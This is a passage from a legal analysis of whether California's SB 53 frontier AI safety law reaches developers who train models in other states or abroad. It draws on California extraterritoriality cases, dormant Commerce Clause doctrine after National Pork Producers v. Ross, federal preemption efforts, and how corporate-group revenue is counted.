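Under the act's wording, a developer would have to change its activities to avoid coverage, since moving them elsewhere would not be enough. It could stay under 10^26 operations, which may become easier as training methods improve. Josephson expected this and proposed that experts regularly review the threshold, a job that SB 53 gives to the Department of Technology.

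Josephson's argument is harder to apply to SB 53 because he had in mind a rule that covers all models regardless of where developers train them. SB 53 doesn't say where the training must take place, and courts presume that a statute governs only conduct inside the state unless the legislature shows otherwise. If a court decided that SB 53 covers only training done in California, the target would become elastic again, because a developer could avoid the law by using a data center in Texas. If the court looked instead at where managers direct the training, moving the chips would make little difference.

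The wording of SB 53 strongly supports the claim that the location of the chips is not part of any trigger, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the act covers every developer in the world. If the act applied everywhere because it states no geographic limit, a laboratory in Paris with no Californian customers, staff or chips would have to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it is hard to believe that legislators intended this.

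A developer that moves to New York or Illinois may face similar duties, because both states have frontier AI laws that cover safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The table assumes that a developer moves its chips from California to Texas and changes nothing else. It reflects the wording of each rule and excludes any limits a court might impose.

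| Duty | Trigger | Effect of moving the compute |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | None |
| SB 53: comply with the framework | The company's own commitments | None on the duty; breaches and evidence may be in Texas |
| SB 53: publish a report on release | Making a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party | None |
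| SB 53: send summaries of risk from internal use | An assessment of that risk by a large developer; due every three months by default | None |
| SB 53: report incidents within 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | None |
| SB 53: warn an authority within 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | May change which authority is appropriate |
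| SB 53: make no false statements | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, compliance with the framework | None, unless the statement is about the chips |
| SB 53: do not punish or silence safety staff | Retaliation, or a contract or policy that prevents protected disclosures | None |
| AB 2013: post training data documentation | Making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians | None |
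| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice | Gives the company an argument that the act took place in Texas |
| Power plant certification | Building more than 100 MW of backup generation in California | Removes the duty |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): check customers and be able to shut down their computing | Operating a large cluster when a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model | Could change which company owes the duty; no customer checks if the developer uses its own chips |

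## Deciding whether a California statute covers conduct outside the state

SB 53 is one of many California statutes that do not specify where they apply. Courts reading such a statute start by assuming that the Legislature meant to govern only conduct inside California. This is called the presumption against extraterritoriality. Because it is a rule for working out what legislators intended, they can overcome it by making a wider intention clear. The US Constitution sets separate limits that apply even when that intention is clear.

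A company's activities often cross state lines, so a court has to decide which of them the statute addresses before it can say whether the relevant conduct happened in California. Three California Supreme Court decisions show how much depends on that choice.

### Three companies that acted in more than one state

The North Alaska Salmon Company had its head office in San Francisco and packed fish in Alaska. It hired Oscar Anderson in San Francisco for the 1914 season, and he was injured while working in Alaska. California's Industrial Accident Commission awarded him compensation. The court at first upheld the award, on the theory that the state's compensation law had become part of a contract made in California, but it changed its mind on rehearing. Sloss (1916), in *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury*, wrote for the court that the duty to compensate came from the statute, so the case depended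 on whether the statute covered injuries in Alaska, not on where the parties made their contract.

The statute did not specify where an injury had to occur, and Sloss held that this omission was not enough to extend it beyond California. A court will apply a statute to events outside the state only if the Legislature clearly expressed that intention or the court can reasonably infer it from the act's language, "purpose, subject matter or history". Sloss found several signs that the Legislature had not intended this act to apply outside California. Compensation under the act replaced every other liability for the injury, so applying it in Alaska would have overridden Alaska's power to decide what an employer owed someone hurt there. Some of the act's safety provisions expressly applied only in California. And in 1915 the Legislature had added a section covering out-of-state injuries to California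 residents hired in California, which suggested that legislators did not think the original law applied to such injuries. The court annulled Anderson's award.

A developer with managers in San Francisco and chips in Texas looks a lot like the salmon company. If SB 53 is about training runs, as the compensation law was about injuries, a head office in San Francisco is not enough to bring a Texas run under it.

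Joanne Pass sued Diamond Multimedia, a San Jose maker of graphics cards and modems, on behalf of buyers of its shares throughout the United States. She alleged that the company and its executives had inflated the share price with false statements. California's securities law prohibited anyone from making such statements "in this state" to induce others to trade, and the company argued that only people who had traded in California could sue. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999), Justice Baxter, writing for a 5–2 majority, rejected this argument because the law regulated the manipulation of the market, not the purchases it affected. Since the alleged manipulation happened in California, the presumption that state statutes don't apply to conduct outside the state did not bar claims by buyers elsewhere.

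Justice Brown dissented, quoting a drafter of the law who had written that "California cannot rule the United States". She pointed out that voters in 1996 had rejected, three to one, a ballot measure with almost the same ban but without the words "in this state". Those words still limit the law, and in 2012 a San Francisco judge ruled for four of the investment firms that Overstock.com had accused of driving down its share price, according to *Court Rules That Section 25400 Requires That Manipulative Conduct Occur Within California* (2012).

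Oracle, a software company then based in California, employed instructors to train its customers. Three who lived in Colorado and Arizona sued for unpaid overtime. Oracle had classified its instructors as exempt from overtime rules, a decision its managers made mainly at headquarters. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied California's overtime law to the full days and weeks the instructors had worked in California, but refused to apply the Unfair Competition Law to overtime they had worked in other states. The court held that the presumption against applying state law outside California applied to that law "in full force", and that the unlawful act was failing to pay the overtime, not misclassifying the instructors. It left open whether the result would change if Oracle had paid the wages from California, because the agreed facts did not show where it had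 paid them.

Diamond's executives and Oracle's managers all acted in California, but only the conduct alleged against Diamond's executives was itself unlawful. A court therefore asks which act the statute makes unlawful and where that act took place. A relevant decision made in California is not enough by itself, but if the unlawful act took place there, preparations or effects in other states do not defeat the claim.

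The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI may be able to use Oracle's defense. A decision made in San Francisco to run a risky test would help the state's case most if the decision was itself an unfair or unlawful practice, and less if it only led to such a practice at a data center outside California.

### Labor laws with different tests

Some acts have no obvious location. United Airlines, headquartered in Illinois, employed pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but did most of their work outside it. They wanted pay statements that met California's requirements, such as listing their hours and hourly rates. United relied on the presumption against extraterritoriality, while the crews relied on the presumption that a California statute applies to everything within the state's borders.

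In *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc*, Kruger (2020) wrote for a unanimous court that neither presumption could decide the case, because the flight crews' jobs were partly inside and partly outside California. She asked instead "what kinds of California connections will suffice" to trigger the particular law. For pay statements, the employee's principal place of work has to be in California. An employee meets this test by working mostly in California, or by working mostly in no single state but doing some work in California and having their base there, such as a home airport. It doesn't matter where the employee lives, gets paid or pays tax.

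United wanted the only test to be where an employee spent most of their working time. Kruger objected that if every state adopted that rule, many transport workers would have no state's protection, even though railroad workers had asked for the law in 1943. She also rejected a test based on where the unlawful conduct occurred, calling it "hopelessly indeterminate" for pay statements. A company might prepare a statement in one state, decide its contents at headquarters in another and send it to an employee in a third. SB 53 raises the same difficulty, because most of its duties also involve documents.

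On the same day, the court decided *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (Kruger, 2020), a similar case against an airline based in Georgia. It applied the same test to a law on how soon employers must pay wages. It left open how far the minimum wage law reaches, since Delta's pay complied with it anyway. The pay statement law did not cover Dev Oman, a flight attendant with a New York home airport, for his short stops in California, but it did cover Michael Lehr, who lived in Nevada and had a California home airport. Delta's location did not matter, because otherwise companies could avoid California law by moving their operations out of the state.

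The tests can therefore produce different results for the same person. An Oracle instructor from Colorado who taught in San Francisco for a week was entitled to California overtime, but not necessarily to a California pay statement.

SB 53's protections for safety staff are also in the Labor Code, and they do not specify where an employee must work. A risk assessor based in San Francisco would almost certainly keep them during a month at a Texas data center. An assessor based permanently in Texas would have a weaker claim, because many Labor Code provisions concern work in California. But Kruger limited her test to pay statements and noted that it might not suit other laws, such as those against harassment. If managers in San Francisco adopted a policy that silences safety staff, the Texas assessor could argue that the unlawful act happened in California. Adopting such a policy itself breaks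 SB 53, whereas Oracle's managers broke no law just by choosing a classification. The argument would be stronger if the San Francisco managers had also ordered a dismissal. If the managers were in Texas too, little would connect the claim to California. An assessor who works from home in Los Angeles for a Texas developer would probably be protected. Contractors would have no protection in any state, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

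### Two readings of SB 53

SB 53 can be read narrowly, to cover only developers that train frontier models inside California, or broadly, to cover frontier developers wherever they train.

If a statute doesn't say whether it applies outside California, courts have reason to read it as limited to the state. The compensation law in Anderson's case and the Unfair Competition Law in Oracle's didn't say, and the court confined both to California. The Legislature also knows how to extend a law beyond the state, as it did in 1915. Even removing a geographic limit may not show that it intended to do so. In 2013 legislators dropped the words "in this state" from a different section of the securities law, but *Has California Lost Its Jurisdictional Anchor For Securities Fraud Actions?* (2014), which gives one lawyer's opinion, doubts that they meant to cover sales entirely outside California.

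Another argument for the narrow reading is that courts assume the Legislature did not want to create conflicts with other states, and New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws. This carries less weight, because California courts have a separate method for resolving such conflicts. They ask whether the two states' laws differ, then whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law to the case. If both do, the court applies the law of the state whose interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. In Oracle's case, Arizona had no overtime law and Colorado's covered only work in Colorado, so there was hardly any conflict. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney*, California's privacy law truly conflicted with Georgia's. The California Supreme Court chose California's law because applying Georgia's would have harmed California residents' privacy more than applying California's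 would have harmed Georgia's interests. A developer that has to report to both California and New York can usually comply with both laws by filing two reports.

The best argument for the broad reading rests on the acts that SB 53 penalizes: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Training a model determines who owes these duties, but it does not itself violate the act. SB 53 regulates how companies make and disclose decisions about safety, which they can do in San Francisco while the chips run in Texas. On this view, the training run in Texas is like the out-of-state share purchases in Diamond's case, which did not take the false statements outside California law.

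The act's purpose also supports applying it to training outside California. The Legislature wanted developers to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information about their models. The largest known AI data centers are all outside California, so a law limited to training in the state would apply to few, if any, of the companies legislators had in mind. Courts try to avoid such results. One reason the California Supreme Court gave for covering Oracle's visiting instructors was that excluding them would encourage employers to bring in unprotected workers from other states.

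SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which probably helps the state only in doubtful cases. Courts also construe California's wage laws liberally, and in United's case this supported extending the pay statement law to crews who did not work mostly in any one state. But those crews still had to be based in California.

The broad reading is much more convincing for a company that makes its safety decisions in California and has only its chips elsewhere than for a laboratory with no connection to the state. *California Focuses on Large AI Models*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes SB 53 as covering models "made available to users in California", but the act's definitions contain no such limit. The firm may have assumed that some connection to California is required, as a court might. But if users were the only connection that counted, the act would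 not cover a San Francisco developer that sold its model only in Germany, and nothing in the wording supports that exemption.

The court decisions discussed above concern other statutes, so they can guide a reading of SB 53 but do not settle it. The state agencies involved have little power to settle the question either. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the act covers, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations on which federal incident reporting rules a developer can follow instead of California's, but the act gives it no express power to decide who is a frontier developer. A court decision on SB 53 itself would count for more than decisions on other statutes, so it is worth checking for one before relying on either reading.

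### A Texas training run directed from two places

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model in a Texas data center using 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. The developer then sells online access to customers across the United States, including Californians.

In one version, the executives, safety team and lawyers all work in San Francisco. In the other, they all work in Austin and the company has no office in California. The chips are in Texas in both versions, so any difference in the answers comes from where the people work. The table gives the most likely answers if a court follows the cases above.

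| SB 53 duty | Directed from San Francisco | Directed from Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Applies | Doubtful |
| Comply with the framework | Applies to failures in San Francisco; arguable for those only in Texas | Doubtful |
| Publish a report on release | Applies | Probably applies, because Californians can use the model |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Applies | Doubtful |
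| Report incidents within 15 days | Applies | Arguable if the harm is in California; otherwise doubtful |
| Warn an authority within 24 hours | Applies, though the right authority may be in Texas | Arguable if the danger is in California; otherwise doubtful |
| Make no false statements | Applies | Probably applies to statements aimed at Californians |
| Do not punish or silence safety staff | Applies to staff based in California; arguable for others | Probably applies only to staff based in California |

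In the San Francisco version, the people who should write and publish the framework and prepare the summaries of risk from internal use work in California, so a failure to do either happens there. In the Austin version, the only connections are that Californians can read the company's website and that the summaries go to a California office. Kruger gave no weight to where employees received their pay statements, and a Sacramento mailing address is likewise weak evidence of which senders the Legislature had in mind. The state could still argue that the model is as dangerous to Californians when its developer is in Austin, but that is true of a model trained anywhere in the world.

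If the safety team in San Francisco skips an assessment the company promised in its framework, the breach happens in California. The location is less clear if a technician in Texas copies the weights without the required approval. The company could compare this to Anderson's injury, which happened in another state and fell outside California law despite the San Francisco head office. The state would reply that the company itself must implement the framework, and that its managers failed to make the controls work. That reply is persuasive if the managers knew that staff were ignoring the rule, and weaker if one technician broke it once. If the managers were in Austin, both the breach and the poor supervision would be outside California.

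When the San Francisco company releases a model, it owes a report regardless of where its customers are, because the people who should publish it are in California. Customers' location matters more for the Austin company. Making a model available to someone in Los Angeles happens at least partly in California, which gives the state a reasonable case for requiring a report. That connection would disappear if the company blocked Californian users.

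Suppose the model injures people in Ohio, and the safety team in San Francisco finds out but doesn't report it within 15 days. The failure to report happens in California, although the injuries and the chips are elsewhere. If the team is in Austin, California has little basis for applying the act unless the model also hurt people in California. Even then, the act doesn't list harm to Californians as a condition, so a court would have to infer that connection from the act's purpose. The same reasoning applies to the 24-hour warning.

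The state's claims over **false statements** are among its strongest in either version. Baxter explained that a statement is made in California if a person there makes it or if someone willfully disseminates it there. The San Francisco company's statements normally meet the first condition. A false safety claim that the Austin company promotes to Californian customers arguably meets the second. Baxter was interpreting a law that contained the words "in this state", which SB 53 does not, but a court that applied the presumption to SB 53 could draw a similar line.

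## Checking a rule against constitutional limits on state power

If a court reads SB 53 to cover a developer whose staff and chips are all in Texas, California would still have to show that the US Constitution lets it regulate that developer. The main obstacle is the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it unjustifiably, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

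A challenger can argue that a state law discriminates against business from other states, that it directly controls transactions wholly outside the state, or that its burden on interstate commerce far outweighs its local benefits. A law that survives one of these arguments can still fail on another.

### Milk, beer and cantaloupes

Courts generally strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses, without looking much further. In 1935, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a New York law that barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk there unless they received the minimum price the state guaranteed its own farmers. The law kept farmers with better pasture or lower costs from undercutting New York's, and the Court has since compared it to a tariff. SB 53 gives a developer in Texas the same duties as one in San Francisco, so it should pass this test. A version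 that waived a fee for companies training their models in California would probably fail.

The best-known wording of the direct control test comes from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required beer merchants from other states to affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighboring states, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down. The Court reasoned that a state may not apply its law to commerce "wholly outside" its borders, even if that commerce affects people inside them (quoted in Mason and Knoll, *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, 2024). It also said courts should look at a law's "practical effect" and ask what would happen if every state passed a similar one.

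Taken literally, this would invalidate many ordinary laws. If one state sets a high minimum wage, for example, some low-paid work may move to neighboring states. Mason and Knoll point out that nobody thinks this makes the minimum wage unconstitutional.

The third test is named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order requiring growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, although they could pack them more efficiently elsewhere. Under *Pike*, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". A comparable AI law would require Californian developers to train in California despite its high electricity prices.

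### What the pork case rejected and left open

California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that *Healy* prohibited it because its practical effect was to control farms outside California.

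The pork producers lost in the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that control commerce elsewhere, and the other four justices agreed that no such rule existed. He explained that the earlier milk and beer cases concerned laws protecting local businesses, and that their broad language had to be read in that context. He noted that many state laws, "maybe most", influence behavior in other states, including income taxes and environmental rules. Companies that choose to sell in several states must normally comply with the laws of each.

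The justices split over *Pike*. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the farm groups had not alleged a substantial burden. The other five justices thought they had, and four of those five, all but Barrett, dissented in part and would have let the *Pike* claim continue. The test survives because six justices did not accept that judges cannot do this kind of weighing.

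The decision also left room for a narrower rule against states directly regulating out-of-state transactions. In a footnote, Gorsuch discussed *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which a plurality of the court refused to enforce an Illinois securities law that directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state by people with no connection to it. Gorsuch wrote that Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California. He added that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins, and that the basis for doing so may lie elsewhere in the Constitution, such as the Due Process Clause.

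Denning (2023), writing in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, concluded that extraterritoriality is no longer a branch of the dormant Commerce Clause. Mason and Knoll read the decision more narrowly, as rejecting the farm groups' sweeping version of the doctrine without abandoning the doctrine or defining what remained of it. Their reading fits the footnote better. Even if Denning is right, a law aimed at people with no connection to California could still violate another part of the Constitution.

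### Two cases that California lost

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to the situation of a San Francisco developer with chips in Texas. In both, California tried to regulate a person or goods with a real connection to the state.

California's Resale Royalty Act required anyone selling a work of fine art to pay the artist 5% of the price if "the seller resides in California or the sale takes place in California". Artists and their estates sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015), Judge Graber gave the example of a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The act required a royalty on that sale even if the sculpture, the artist and the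 buyer had never been to California. Relying on *Healy*, the court struck out the words about the seller's residence but kept the rule for sales in California.

Judge Reinhardt dissented in part. He agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses for sales in New York. But he thought it could require a Californian to hand over a small part of the proceeds after the sale, since that would not regulate the sale itself.

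In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the Ninth Circuit blocked California's health department from enforcing its medical waste rule against a company's disposal of waste outside the state. Daniels, an Illinois company, collected medical waste in California and handled it at a facility in Fresno. California law generally required incineration, but the state had no suitable incinerators, so Daniels shipped the waste elsewhere. In 2014 it sent about 320,000 pounds to Kentucky and Indiana, which allowed cheaper methods, and the department imposed a $618,000 penalty. Judge Fernandez held that Daniels would probably win its constitutional claim. Although the waste came from California and Daniels held a California permit, he found that "some nexus" with the state was not enough to justify regulating transactions wholly outside it.

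*Ross* weakened the reasoning of both decisions because both treated *Healy*'s broad language as a general rule. The Ninth Circuit had already taken a narrower view in 2021, when it ruled on the pork case before the Supreme Court did. According to Mason and Knoll, it held that the extraterritoriality doctrine applied only to laws regulating prices. The incineration rule was plainly not a price law, and it is doubtful that a resale royalty is one.

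But the Supreme Court upheld the pork ruling on other grounds and did not overrule either earlier decision. Later Ninth Circuit panels must follow both decisions unless a newer ruling clearly conflicts with them. The facts also differ from those of the pork case, because in the earlier cases California was trying to regulate sales and waste disposal that took place entirely in other states. California could respond that Gorsuch's footnote concerned people with "no connection" to the regulating state, and that this did not describe the art sellers or Daniels. The safest view is that both decisions still bind lower courts but would be vulnerable in the Supreme Court. A lawyer relying on either should first check newer decisions, starting with the Ninth Circuit's *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), a case about California card rooms.

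### Do state AI laws export one state's policy?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) that state rules on AI development exceed the states' authority. He testified in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. He argued that a developer cannot feasibly do a separate training run for each state, because a run may take months and huge amounts of computing. So if one state's rules change how a developer trains a model, people everywhere get a changed or delayed model, although most of them cannot vote in that state.

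He thought *Ross* did not justify such rules, because Proposition 12 did not force farmers to change their whole production process or the product itself. But a model trained to meet one state's requirements would differ from one trained to meet another's.

The difference is real, but it does not establish a constitutional violation. Frazier's argument is largely about effects in other states, and *Ross* held that such effects are not enough to invalidate a law. Frazier also argued that because all states are equal, California's size should give it no extra authority. In a part of *Ross* that only Thomas and Barrett joined, Gorsuch drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same principle. He reasoned that if courts struck down laws because they came from a state with a large market, voters in small states would have more power over sales in their own state than Californians have over sales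 in theirs.

Mason and Knoll accept that a state may regulate conduct inside its borders, some conduct elsewhere by its residents, and some outside conduct that has effects inside the state, but they think this power has limits. Knoll joined a brief supporting the farm groups in *Ross*, and both share Frazier's concern about people having to obey laws they had no say in making.

A rule that gives California broad power over conduct in other states would give the same power to states whose policies Californians dislike. Florey's *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* describes state laws and bills aimed at people who seek abortions in other states or help others get them. If California claimed power over a lawful training run in Texas, it would have difficulty denying Texas power over a lawful medical procedure in California.

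Frazier's argument works best against a law that dictates how developers train their models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and report, which they can do without changing a model's weights. Frazier would let states police deceptive practices and set disclosure duties in particular contexts, but he would leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

Mason and Knoll suggest a way to separate ordinary overlap from overreach, based on a test the Supreme Court uses for state taxes. Suppose every state claimed authority on the same basis as the state whose law is challenged. If two or more states would then inevitably regulate the same activity, a court could presume the law is too broad. The royalty act would have failed this test because, if every state covered both sales by its residents and sales within its borders, the Californian selling her sculpture in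 New York would have owed a royalty under both states' laws. Courts have not adopted this test for regulations, but it helps in comparing possible AI rules.

### Three rules for frontier developers

SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework does not favor Californian companies. Neither would two hypothetical rules: a condition on selling frontier models to Californians, and a requirement to get a California license for any large training run anywhere in the world. The discrimination test is therefore unlikely to decide a challenge to any of the three.

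**The publication duty** is likely to survive a constitutional challenge when the developer's managers and safety staff work in San Francisco. They write and publish the document in California, and the act sets no rules for the Texas data center. The burden is also modest, since writing a framework and reviewing it once a year costs little compared with a frontier training run, and the state gets information about risks that could kill Californians. The company must also follow its framework in Texas, but it chose most of the commitments itself.

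The same duty is harder to defend if it applies to a developer with no Californian staff, customers or other business there. Applied that way, it would resemble the Illinois law in Gorsuch's footnote. Courts prefer to read an ambiguous statute to avoid a serious constitutional problem, which is another reason to expect them to require some connection to California.

SB 53 does not limit its coverage to developers that do business in California. Legislators could add that limit, as they did in SB 253, California's law on greenhouse gas emissions. According to the court order in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, SB 253 covers companies that do business in California and have annual revenue over $1 billion, and more than 5,300 companies are expected to qualify. They must disclose their direct emissions from all sources they own or control.

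**A condition on sales** might bar anyone from selling Californians access to a frontier model unless an independent evaluator has tested it. This is the closest of the three to Proposition 12. In the art case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished two earlier California laws, a low-carbon standard for fuel used in the state and a ban on selling foods such as foie gras there. Both affected producers elsewhere, but they regulated what happened in California, as a sales condition would. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected another challenge to Proposition 12, in the unpublished *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Bonta*.

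Goldsmith and Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on how reliably a service can tell which state a user is in. A developer that sells access through accounts can check billing addresses and network locations, and block Californians if it doesn't want to comply. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has much less control over who gets them. California's condition could then determine whether it publishes the model at all, which would strengthen a challenge under *Pike*.

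The burden also depends on what the condition requires. A developer can test a finished model, or add a filter for Californian users, without retraining it. A ban on models trained with certain data could require retraining, which would cost far more than a test, and the developer might have to use the new model everywhere. Frazier's objection is strongest against such a ban. Five justices thought the costs of changing pig stalls might be substantial, so some of them could well take the cost of retraining a frontier model seriously. A challenger would still have to persuade a court that the burden clearly exceeded the benefit to Californians.

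**The training license** is the weakest of the three rules. If California required its approval before anyone could start a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a Texas company would need California's permission to use chips in Texas, even if Texas allowed the run and the company never planned to sell the model to a Californian. California would be controlling the run itself, before there was any product to keep out of the state. Fernandez objected to the same feature of the medical waste rule. California had used that rule to punish Daniels for disposing of waste in ways that were legal where it did so.

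If every state required the same license, one training run would need 50 approvals, and any state could stop it. The license requirement would therefore fail Mason and Knoll's proposed test. It would also burden developers more than a duty to publish would, because a delay in one state could leave a cluster of expensive chips idle.

California's best argument would be that a dangerous model could harm Californians wherever its developer trained it. States have some power over harmful acts committed elsewhere, but *Ross* cites an old rule that a state may not prosecute another state's citizen for acts outside the state unless they were intended to cause harm within it and did so. Someone who mails a bomb to Los Angeles meets that condition, but a company that merely starts a training run in Texas does not. The risk may be serious, but at that stage it is uncertain and no greater for Californians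 than for anyone else. A rule that applied when the developer released the model in California, or when the model caused harm there, would be much easier to defend.

### Whether a California headquarters changes the answer

Mason and Knoll distinguish nexus, which is whether a state has enough connection to a person or activity to regulate it at all, from extraterritoriality, which is whether the state regulates too broadly. A developer's headquarters in San Francisco largely answers a nexus objection but not necessarily an extraterritoriality objection, because the seller in the art case lived in California and the state still could not regulate her sale in New York.

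If California required a license only for companies based in the state, a developer with chips in Texas would cite that case. California would have a better reply than it had in 2015, because the company directs the training run from San Francisco, whereas no part of the sculpture's sale had to happen in California. The state could also rely on Reinhardt's distinction between regulating Californians and regulating outsiders, and on the footnote in *Ross*.

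The wording of the license would therefore matter. Requiring approval to *direct* a large training run from an office in California regulates activity in the state, but requiring Californian companies to get approval to *conduct* one anywhere has the same weakness as the royalty act. Even the better version would have a large effect on a Texas data center, and a court might decide that it really regulated the chips. A developer could also avoid it more easily, by moving the people directing the run out of state.

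California once required public companies with their principal offices in the state to appoint women to their boards. Mason and Knoll note that a rule based on headquarters could conflict with the law of the state where a company is incorporated, often Delaware. A California court blocked the requirement under the state constitution's equal protection clause, so the case did not settle how much authority California has over a company because it is headquartered there.

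The table estimates how each rule would fare if it clearly covered the developer in question. It assumes that the chips are in Texas.

| Rule | Developer run from San Francisco | Developer run from Austin, with Californian customers | Developer with no connection to California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Very likely valid | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
| Have a model tested before selling it to Californians | Very likely valid | Very likely valid | Does not apply |
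| Get a license for the training run | Doubtful; stronger if it covers directing the run from California | Probably invalid | Almost certainly invalid |

### Conduct in other countries

The Commerce Clause covers trade with foreign nations as well as trade among the states, and courts examine state laws that affect foreign trade more closely. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a California property tax on Japanese shipping containers that Japan already taxed. Besides the double taxation, the court was concerned that a state tax could prevent the federal government from speaking with one voice in foreign trade. A state law that affects foreign companies can still be constitutional. In 1994, the court let California use the worldwide income of Barclays, a British banking group, to calculate the group's state tax.

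A state law can also interfere with the president's foreign policy, even if it passes every Commerce Clause test. California once required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The federal government had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims differently. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that California could not enforce its law.

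The insurance law struck down in *Garamendi* resembles SB 53 in that both require companies to disclose information about activities that may have taken place abroad. If Google DeepMind's researchers used a frontier model internally in London, the risk summary the company sent to California would describe conduct in England. *Garamendi* does not invalidate SB 53's disclosure duty, because the insurance law failed for conflicting with a specific federal policy. SB 53 would be at greater risk if the United States and Britain agreed on a system for sharing information about frontier models and California's requirements interfered with it.

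California can usually set conditions on a foreign company's sales in the state. The producers who challenged the foie gras ban included farmers from Quebec, and the Ninth Circuit treated the ban as a regulation of sales in California. A Paris laboratory that offers a model to Californians is in a similar position. But requiring a California license for a training run in France would raise all the problems of requiring one for a training run in Texas, and could also cause a dispute with another country.

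### Federal preemption in late 2026

Congress could make much of this analysis irrelevant by preempting, or overriding, state AI laws, but it has not done so for SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal preemption attempt since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft targeted state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would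 Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), so SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for preemption, while laws on how people use AI might survive. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to outlast November's midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

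## Identifying which company in a group owes the duty

SB 53 adds up the revenue of a whole corporate group but places its duties on individual companies, so one company in a group can owe every duty in the act while the others owe none. For a group like Google's, whose AI laboratory has staff in California and London, which company owes the duties also affects how strong California's claim is, because the act's likely reach depends heavily on where that company's people make decisions.

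### Whose revenue counts

The California Legislature defined affiliates by control, whether direct or through intermediaries, so a laboratory is still its parent's affiliate when a chain of holding companies separates them. The controller can also be an individual. If one founder controls both a carmaker and an AI laboratory, the carmaker's sales count toward the laboratory's $500 million threshold.

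The act does not define control. California's Corporations Code defines affiliates in almost the same words and describes control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, so a court might well borrow that definition of control. The law firm Steptoe writes that affiliates could include "major investors", but under this definition a large stake is not enough without power over management.

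Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in sales trains a frontier model, and a company with $50 billion in revenue owns 30% of its shares. The laboratory is a large frontier developer if the investor can appoint most of its board. If the investor has only its shareholder votes and a board seat, the laboratory is probably an ordinary frontier developer, which does not need a safety framework and cannot receive a civil penalty under the act.

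The test covers the previous calendar year, although Steptoe calls it the fiscal year. A company whose accounts run from July to June may have to recalculate.

The act also does not specify whether sales between affiliates count toward a group's revenue. Suppose a laboratory earns $300 million from customers and pays $250 million of it to a sister company for research. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, but outsiders paid the group only $300 million. Consolidated accounts leave out internal sales, and a court would probably do the same, since otherwise a group could become "large" just through payments between its own companies.

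### A subsidiary with no outside revenue

Suppose a parent company earns $10 billion a year and owns a research subsidiary with no outside customers. The subsidiary's staff plan and carry out a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Which company is the large frontier developer?

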